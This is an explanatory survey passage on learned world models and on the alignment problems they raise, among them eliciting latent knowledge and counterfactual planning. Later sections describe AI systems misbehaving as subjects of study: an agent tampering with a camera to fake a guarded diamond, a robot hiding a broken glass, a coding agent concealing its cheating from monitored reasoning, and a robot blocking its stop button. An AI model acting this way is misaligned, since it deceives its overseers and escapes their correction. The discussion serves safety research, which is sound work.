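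The main experiment trained transformers on generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each route was written as an origin, a destination and a list of directions, such as "north" or "southwest". Some transformers learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some from random walks. All predicted legal turns almost 100% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

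Vafa and colleagues then applied two stricter tests. *Compression* checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two different routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. *Distinction* checks whether, after two routes that lead to different situations, the model identifies the continuations that are possible in one but not the other. They also tested detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. A model with a correct map would score 1 on both tests and always produce valid routes.

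| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with random changes | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The map Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors did not seem to explain this, because adding errors to correct routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to Manhattan's real street map. They found similar inconsistency in language models. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people, but scored only 0.21 on compression.

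In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited this activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the right move for the new position more than half the time, which shows that it uses the map.

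The model's errors came from losing track of the taxi's position. It stores about 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can take over. This happened most when the taxi had already made many moves and was still far from its destination, a situation that almost never occurred in training. In the compression test, the model had placed both routes at the correct intersection in all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 it failed, and the errors came later, during the continuations. Continually strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

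This corrects the explanation for the failures, but the risk to a user is the same, because a taxi with a perfect map but the wrong position still turns where there is no street. The original explanation is also more plausible for the other models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position for only 13% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on the altered routes.

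Other researchers have improved the training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. It scored 0.71 on compression and produced valid routes 95% of the time at a detour rate of 75%. Ordinary training of the same length gave 0.65 and 85%. Training to predict several future turns also reached 95% on detours but only 0.64 on compression, so scores on the two tests do not always improve together. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) did find that predicting several turns improved compression, but it tested detours at a rate of only 1%.

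The training routes made the largest difference. A model trained only on efficient trips had little data about the streets that efficient drivers avoid. A household robot's world model trained only on skilled demonstrations would probably have a similar weakness. Hafner and colleagues included ordinary Minecraft play in Dreamer 4's training for a related reason.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict well without learning the mechanism that produces its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999).

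They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, and three of the five omitted distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor that received the true masses and positions.

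Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the transformer's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

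Their models still learned gravity only when given just the last two positions. A model restricted in this way represented the force almost exactly, with an $R^2$ of 0.999. With 100 positions, the $R^2$ for the force fell to about 0.9, but the model represented the size and shape of the elliptical orbit almost exactly. In effect, it fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve. It also predicted distant positions more accurately than the model that had learned the force.

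Choosing the most accurate predictor would therefore have meant choosing the ellipse. The ellipse works until something knocks the planet off course and makes most of the earlier positions misleading. A model that calculates forces from the latest positions could continue from the new course. Liu and colleagues expect this kind of advantage but did not test it. The advantage matters for agents because their actions often interrupt earlier patterns.

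### Actions people chose and actions an agent chooses

Suppose an AI assistant is negotiating for someone. It can concede an item or repeat its offer with a justification, and it needs to predict which is more likely to make the other person accept. Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $a$ the next message and $Y$ the response. A model can learn $P(Y \mid h, a)$ from recorded negotiations, which is the chance of each response when a negotiator sent that message. The assistant needs the interventional prediction, $P(Y \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a))$, where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that it sends the message regardless of the reasons people usually have for sending it.

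In half of the recorded negotiations, suppose the other person is already inclined to agree and accepts on the next turn 80% of the time. In the other half they accept 20% of the time. The choice of message makes no difference in either case. Human negotiators can hear the other person's tone, and they concede in 90% of the promising negotiations, to close the deal, but in only 10% of the others. The transcripts do not record tone. If $u$ is the other person's inclination, the two probabilities are

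$$P(Y \mid h, a) = \sum_u P(Y \mid h, a, u)\, P(u \mid h, a),$$

$$P(Y \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_u P(Y \mid h, a, u)\, P(u \mid h).$$

In the transcripts, acceptance follows a concession 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and follows a repeated offer only 26% of the time. If the assistant chose the message itself, acceptance would follow 50% of the time whichever it chose. An assistant that trusted the transcripts would therefore keep making concessions that don't make acceptance more likely. More transcripts would make the 74% more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

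Recorded data can support the right forecast if the history contains everything that influenced both the choice of message and the response, and if the records include enough examples of each message in similar situations. Developers can rarely confirm that the history of a conversation is this complete. Assigning messages at random removes the need for this check, because the other person's inclination then cannot affect which message they receive.

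### An audit of tests with real people

*The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, October 2026) examines how researchers test forecasts about people. It looks for experiments in which the system or the experimenter chose an action, a real person responded, and the researchers compared that response with a forecast that took the action into account. The forecast had to use only information available when the action was chosen.

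Of the 113 works they examined, published between 1999 and 2026, 106 had a main evaluation they could classify.

| What the main evaluation tested | Works |
|---|---|
| What another agent currently thinks or feels | 25 |
| Whether the system achieved its goal | 40 |
| What followed the actions in recorded data | 32 |
| How a person responded to an assigned action | 9 |

Only two of the nine works in the last row scored a valid forecast, and both assigned the action at random. Some of the others tested forecasts on the data used to fit them, or reported how people responded without scoring a forecast.

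Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in the 25 works that used language models, and none met the conditions. The 25 include the social world models of Zhou and colleagues, Fei and Zhao, and Yu and colleagues.

The audit covers only its own sample, so it can't show how common such tests are in the field. Both valid cases turned up only in a late search for such cases, so there may be others. Language models proposed the initial classifications, and one author, who knew the hypothesis, reviewed them all. A second author independently checked the decisive cases and identified the same two as valid. Jiang and Wang also broadened their written inclusion rule after assembling the sample, though dropping the affected works does not change the result. A missing test also doesn't show that a model would have failed it.

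In one of the valid cases, Harold Soh and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned people to watch a robot succeed or fail at some tasks, then predicted how much those people would trust it with other tasks. In the other, Travis Mandel and colleagues (2014) studied an educational game that chose its next teaching action at random. They used data the model had not seen to score predictions of what learners did next.

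Mandel and colleagues also found that as these predictions improved, the teaching policy chosen with the model earned less reward. This is an example of objective mismatch involving real people. One possible cause is that a more detailed model fits learners' ordinary behaviour better but has fewer examples of each teaching action's effects, which leaves more errors for the planner to exploit.

### A one-step experiment

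Jiang and Wang propose a small experiment that would test a negotiation assistant's forecasts directly:

1. The researchers write two complete messages, one conceding an item and one repeating the offer with a justification. They show both to participants when asking for consent.
2. They train three predictors on other participants and then stop updating them. One predictor sees only the conversation, one sees only which message the assistant will send, and one sees both.
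3. At a chosen turn, the predictors record their forecasts for both messages. A coin flip then decides which message the assistant sends.
4. The researchers record whether the person accepts on the next turn, and score each forecast by its squared error.

Suppose the predictor that sees only the conversation gives a 50% chance of acceptance, and the one that sees both gives 70%. If the person accepts, their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.09, so the full predictor is better by 0.16. If the person refuses, it is worse by 0.24. If the reply is lost, the researchers can report both results.

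The full predictor passes only if it clearly beats both other predictors on average. Beating the predictor that sees only the conversation shows that knowing the message helps. Beating the one that sees only the message shows that the full predictor has learned something about the particular conversation, not just which message works better on average.

This experiment would show that the model trained on transcripts predicts worse than a constant forecast of 50%. For events that really have a 50% chance, the model's forecasts of 74% and 26% give an average squared error of 0.31, while the constant forecast gives 0.25. However, the experiment covers only one reply to two fixed messages. It can't show how the same person would have responded to the other message, or whether a concession damages the negotiator's position later.

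### Testing social forecasts in practice

Randomised trials are the most direct way to test such forecasts, but they need many people when effects are small. If one message raises acceptance from 50% to 55%, researchers need about 1,560 people per message for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Agents with many users could collect this evidence gradually by choosing at random between two harmless actions when their predicted values are almost the same. This would sacrifice little, and the agents' records would then include randomly assigned actions as well as preferred ones.

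Developers should also record forecasts before the outcome is known, including forecasts for the actions the agent rejected. This prevents them from choosing a test afterwards that favours the model, and lets them check whether events forecast at 20% happen about 20% of the time. The outcome has to come from a source other than the model. For a shopping chatbot trained with RLHS, for example, developers could compare the simulated purchase with whether the customer kept the product.

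These checks have to continue after deployment, because people adapt. When the care-home resident began to throw away skipped pills, the robot's old estimate became wrong, and only an independent count of the pills would have revealed the error. Guardrails also limit what people can learn from monitoring. If a guardrail blocks every attempt to silently move a walking frame, nobody learns whether the forecast 2.4% chance of a fall was right.

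Testing that forecast by moving the frames of sleeping people at random would be too dangerous. Safer experiments still require consent, particularly when an agent is trying to influence someone. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum, without telling its users, to test whether the comments changed people's minds. The forum's moderators objected strongly. Jiang and Wang propose telling participants about the possible messages, which respects their choice but may change how they respond.

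For serious harms, researchers could test parts of a forecast separately. The 2.4% combined the chances that the person gets up, reaches for the old place and then falls. Without changing anything, a robot could record how often the person gets up. With consent, researchers could move a cup instead of a walking frame and see where the person reaches, and they could use medical records to estimate the chance of falling. To combine the results, they would still have to assume that people reach for a walking frame in the dark the way they reach for a cup, which the cup experiment can't test.

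## Whether human values can be located in the model

Even when a model passes every test of its forecasts, it may be unclear which of its variables matter to people. A household robot might correctly predict that its owner will smile, eat less and go to bed early tomorrow. To judge that outcome, the robot has to connect these predictions to the owner's happiness. Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from a learned model left this step to the designer.

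### The pointers problem

John Wentworth described the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care mostly about things they infer, such as whether a friend is happy, and not about raw sensations. Statisticians call a quantity that nobody observes directly a *latent variable*. If $Z$ stands for the latent variables in a person's model of the world $M$, the person judges an action $a$ by its expected utility,

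$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, u(Z) \mid a, M \,\right].$$

The inputs to $u$ are variables in the person's model. An AI system has a different model, so its designers need to work out which of its variables, if any, correspond to $Z$.

Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of the worlds contain a genocide in a country that gets little attention. Most pictures of these worlds don't show it, so the person ranks them about as highly as peaceful ones. A few pictures, taken from news reports, show mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The system could conclude that people dislike mass graves in the news, and aim for worlds where killings stay hidden.

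If the system asked the person to rank actions instead, the person would have to predict the results, and their model of the world might be unable to represent the action, as with genetic engineering for someone who lived before modern biology. Observing what people do can also miss some of their values. Someone may hope that a person who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, but their behaviour won't reveal this hope if none of their choices could affect that person's life.

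Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. For example, a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants real ghosts to be happy, but there may be none. Wentworth concludes that an AI system inherits the person's mistakes if it plans with the person's model, but a better model may not contain the things the person cares about.

### When the model changes

A goal can also lose its meaning after designers have stated it correctly. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) defines an *ontological crisis* as a situation in which an agent replaces its model of the world and its goal refers to things that the new model doesn't contain. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what the goal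 now means.

De Blanc proposed translating the goal through a map from new states to old ones. If $\phi(s \mid s')$ is the probability that the new state $s'$ corresponds to the old state $s$, then

$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, U_{\text{old}}(s).$$

A search program chooses the map and a second one in the opposite direction so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible.

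In de Blanc's test, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four places, then discovers that there are five. The map between the old and new models matches the new right-hand end to the old one with certainty, so the goal stays the same. The new middle place has no clear counterpart, and the map matches it about equally to the old second and third places. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the translated goal would have given the middle place about half the full value. The designer might not want that, but the structure of the corridor doesn't determine what value the middle place should have. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it isn't practical for large models.

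A milder version of this problem arises whenever a learned world model continues to train. WM-PPO worked best when its world model stayed up to date, but it scored predictions written as text. If a developer instead attaches a reward function to the model's compressed states, further training can change what those states represent, and the reward function may then score them incorrectly.

### When a model's report leaves out a harm

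A third problem arises when the model has the relevant information but people can't get at it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and a planner searches for the plan with the highest score. If a plan lets a thief take the diamond but makes the camera show a false image, the predicted video looks perfect.

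To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can supply correct answers only for simple cases, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms, for example by checking whether the diamond's coordinates lie inside the vault. A *human simulator* predicts the answer a person would give after watching the video. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it in the vault, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

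Labelling mistakes make training favour a human simulator over the intended direct translator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 training cases, a perfect simulator matches all 10,000 labels, but a perfect translator matches only 9,950.

In its *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers differ between two worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond and one without. A human simulator would fail this test, but a reporter could pass by basing its answers on some irrelevant hidden difference between the worlds, so passing would not guarantee honesty.

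Extra sensors offer a different kind of evidence. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) points out that a failed attempt to tamper with two cameras may leave them showing images that don't match, whereas a failure to protect the diamond leaves both showing an empty stand. But the method can't distinguish an AI system that faked the images from one that protected the cameras against someone else's attempt to fake them.

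### Experiments on hidden knowledge

Researchers have found that language models often contain correct information that doesn't appear in their answers. They usually look for it with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes an experiment in which Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever a prompt contained the name Bob. Probes trained on the middle layers could often still recover the right answer.

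*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a larger gap. Small language models had to recognise which statements followed from some premises. On trials where the model's own answers were right 50.0% of the time, a probe was right 89.8% of the time, and it also worked on kinds of problem absent from its training. To test whether the probe was only detecting plausible sentences, the study included false statements that contained the same words as the true ones with the roles swapped. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe that used the statement without its premises scored 0.59, and one that used both scored 0.92.

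These results support the claim that a network can contain information its answers leave out. They don't solve the problem of the diamond, because the researchers knew the right answers and could train the probes on them. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes generalise reasonably well from limited supervision, but describes the main challenge as generalising to questions that people can't check. A probe trained on human labels might also learn to detect what people would believe rather than what is true. The two match in most experiments, so a high score doesn't show which one the probe detects.

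Some newer methods try to make the model report the information directly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to do the reporting. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells a model during training how good its evaluator is, from poor to excellent, and then asks it to answer as if for an ideal one. This assumes the pattern will hold for an evaluator better than any available in training.

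### Looking for human concepts

If developers could find human concepts in a world model, they could use those concepts to state goals. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that this would be enough to align a powerful AI system, even if its plans and motives remained unreadable. Developers could train the system to pursue the right concept, or keep only its world model and train a new policy on it.

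The argument relies on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that many concepts reflect patterns in the world that any capable learner would find. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent's concept is certain to have a counterpart in another's model. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

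$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0.$$

The first condition, mediation, means that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the observations have in common. The second, redundancy, means that either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty.

Suppose two cameras film a walking frame, and their images have nothing in common except the frame's position. Either image reveals the position, so both conditions hold. If Bob's variable also accounts for everything the images have in common, it must contain the position. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural variable is always a function of such a variable of Bob's. They also prove that only natural variables have this guarantee, because Bob could use either image as his variable, so Alice's must be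 recoverable from each.

Temperature is one of their examples, because every separate part of a gas in equilibrium has the same temperature. This suggests that de Blanc's temperature goal could still apply after the change to quantum physics, as long as both theories make the same predictions about the parts.

The theorem is less likely to cover many of the things people value. One smile, for example, isn't enough to tell whether someone is content. The theorem allows approximations, which helps when records are long. In two batches of 1,000 flips of a biased coin, the same side will almost always come up more often, and two long records of someone's moods might similarly lead to the same conclusion about whether they are generally content. But the only evidence of whether the owner agreed to have the frame moved may be a single remark. The AI system might still represent that agreement,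 but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that work on natural latents offers too few worked examples and connects them only loosely to the mathematics. One commenter on the interpretability proposal was optimistic about finding the concept of a chair in a world model but very pessimistic about finding human values.

### Evidence that networks share concepts

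In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If it were true, concepts found in one model could probably be found in others.

Some of the apparent convergence was a statistical artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common measures of similarity rise with the width of a network even when two representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data, so that one network's representation of a cup might be paired with another's representation of a dog, and measuring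 the similarity that remained by chance.

After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched on which items are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) replied in September that the match in relations extends to the overall structure, and that it weakens mainly when a measure requires exact distances to match. Both studies therefore find shared relations but little shared geometry. Neither compares a network's concepts with what people value, so the results are more encouraging for concepts of ordinary objects, such as cups, than for moral concepts, such as consent.

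Developers may also be able to find a concept but not adjust it separately. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods that divide a network's activity into features. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and changing one feature often affected several concepts. The interpretability proposal mentions a similar problem from earlier work. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower accordingly, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome.

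### Inferring goals from people in the model

A good world model of a household has to predict what its residents do, so it must represent them in some way. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes reading a person's goals from this representation. One program would find the person, called the operator, in the model and extract the policy they seem to follow. A second would infer their utility function, and a planner would then search for actions that score well on it. The proposal is related to inverse planning, but could also use the model's predictions of what the operator would do in situations that never arise.

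The proposal gives each possible utility function $U$ a weight,

$$P(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{q(U)},$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $U$, and $q(U)$ is the share of random policies that would satisfy $U$ at least as well as the operator does. The formula therefore favours simple goals that the operator is unusually good at achieving.

Suppose a resident keeps tea in the drawer but opens the cupboard first out of habit. "Get tea" takes 10 bits to describe, and one random policy in 8 does as well as the resident, so its weight is $2^{-7}$. "Get tea, but always open the cupboard first" fits the behaviour better, since only one random policy in 64 does as well, but it takes 20 bits, so its weight is $2^{-14}$. The formula correctly gives more weight to the simpler goal, under which the detour is a mistake.

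However, "open the cupboard" might take only 8 bits, and one random policy in 16 might do as well as the resident. Its weight would then be $2^{-4}$, eight times that of "get tea", so a robot that used the formula would open cupboards instead of getting tea. The formula doesn't penalise this goal for failing to explain why the resident then goes to the drawer.

To avoid such errors, a program needs some theory of how people make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations can't replace such a theory, because some badly wrong accounts of a person's goals and mistakes are about as simple as the right one. *Finding Goals in the World Model* acknowledges that the inferred utility function might recommend outcomes the operator would reject. It considers this less likely than a close match with the operator's values, but calls it an empirical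 question.

The method also requires listing the agents represented inside a neural network, which nobody knows how to do. Its search might pick out a chess program or even a thermometer instead of the operator. The only implementation was a toy example with very small sets of goals and policies.

Better inference would not recover values that behaviour never expresses. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2023), in which an AI system sees a limited sample of what people care about and has to predict the rest.

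### Goals stated in words

Developers could write the goal down so that it doesn't have to be inferred. StateFactory, for example, compares a description of the predicted state with a description of the goal. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. The agent keeps a written list of objects, rules and candidate goals, and turns its current hypothesis about the goal into a program that computes reward. A planner then uses this program with a coded model of how the game works.

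People can easily inspect this combination because they can read both the goal and the code that scores it. But a game eventually shows whether the agent has won, and that result corrects a wrong hypothesis. A robot whose goal is "the resident is comfortable" gets no such signal, and a language model has to decide whether a predicted state fits the phrase.

Language models probably represent comfort in some form, since people write about it so often. But as with the diamond, there is a risk that a model that learned from written descriptions will predict what an observer would write about the resident, and an observer could miss the pain of someone who never complains.

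### Rewards based on an agent's thoughts

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on an agent's visible behaviour or on the state of the world. Almost every reward function in current use is behaviorist, including learned reward models. He argues that such a function can punish only the lies that someone catches, so he expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught.

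Suppose a robot breaks a glass. It loses 2 points if it reports the breakage, and 10 if it hides the glass and the owner finds out. The owner finds out 10% of the time, so hiding loses 1 point on average and the robot hides the glass. Raising the penalty to 30 increases the average loss from hiding to 3 points, so the robot reports the breakage. But if it finds a hiding place that the owner checks only 5% of the time, the average loss falls to 1.5 points and it hides the glass again.

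Byrnes would prefer a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking, so that planning to deceive could lower its reward even if nobody would ever discover the deception. He believes human social instincts work roughly this way, which would explain why people can feel guilty about things nobody else knows. He admits that the article doesn't explain how such a reward function would avoid the failures he predicts. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he describes two alignment plans, editing an AI system's desires directly or giving it a reward function inspired by human social instincts, and calls both sketchy.

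Training against a reading of an agent's thoughts can also make the reading useless. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding agent when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the agent still cheated often but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. Written reasoning may be easier to disguise than internal activity, so the experiment doesn't rule out Byrnes's idea. But it suggests developers should keep some probes out of training and use them only for checking.

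### Planning in a deliberately altered model

Developers can prevent some harms without locating human values in the model. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) separates the *learning world*, where the agent acts and gathers data, from a *planning world*, where it chooses its actions. The planning world uses the learned transition function and a reward function supplied by the designers, who can deliberately make the planning world differ from reality.

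Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for finishing a job, there is a 20% chance that someone will press its stop button first, and blocking the button reduces the reward by 0.5. In an accurate model, the expected reward is 8 if the robot leaves the button alone and 9.5 if it blocks it, so the robot blocks it. Holtman's planning world leaves out the button's effect, which raises the expected reward for leaving the button alone to 10. The robot therefore leaves it alone, and the button still works in reality.

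The designers still need to identify a few variables, such as whether someone has pressed the button, but these are much easier to find than happiness. Holtman also describes an input terminal that lets people improve the reward function over time and is designed to suppress the agent's incentive to manipulate them.

Holtman acknowledges that indirect incentives remain. If the robot considers threatening people to make them help, its model may predict that the threat will be more effective once they can't reach the button, because the people in the model still believe the button works. A more accurate social world model would make this prediction more reliable. Counterfactual planning therefore limits the damage from a wrong reward function but does not correct the function itself.

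### Disagreement and the remaining judge

Even with a perfect method for reading each person's values, someone would still have to decide how to weigh them against each other. *Finding Goals in the World Model* assumes a single operator and expects the extension to many people to be fairly easy. The walking frame example shows why it might not be. Moving the frame and waking the owner is worth $0.85 - w$, where $w$ is the penalty for waking them, and leaving it in the doorway is worth −0.3. Suppose the owner sets $w$ at 2 and a carer sets it at 0.5. If the robot weighs them equally, $w$ is 1.25 and it leaves the frame where it is. If it gives the carer's view twice the weight, $w$ is 1 and it moves the frame, waking the owner.

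Most of these proposals also end with a learned component that scores predicted states. If that component was trained on human judgements, it is a reward model. In the system that guards the diamond, for example, a model trained on people's ratings scores the predicted videos. A planner can exploit errors in any reward model, including this one.

How much this matters depends on what the component has to judge. A person can open the vault to check whether the diamond is there, or ask the owner whether they agreed to something. But people can check a score for how good an entire outcome is only against more judgements. Developers can therefore depend less on a learned judge by having it answer narrow factual questions, as the specifications and harm estimates described earlier largely do.
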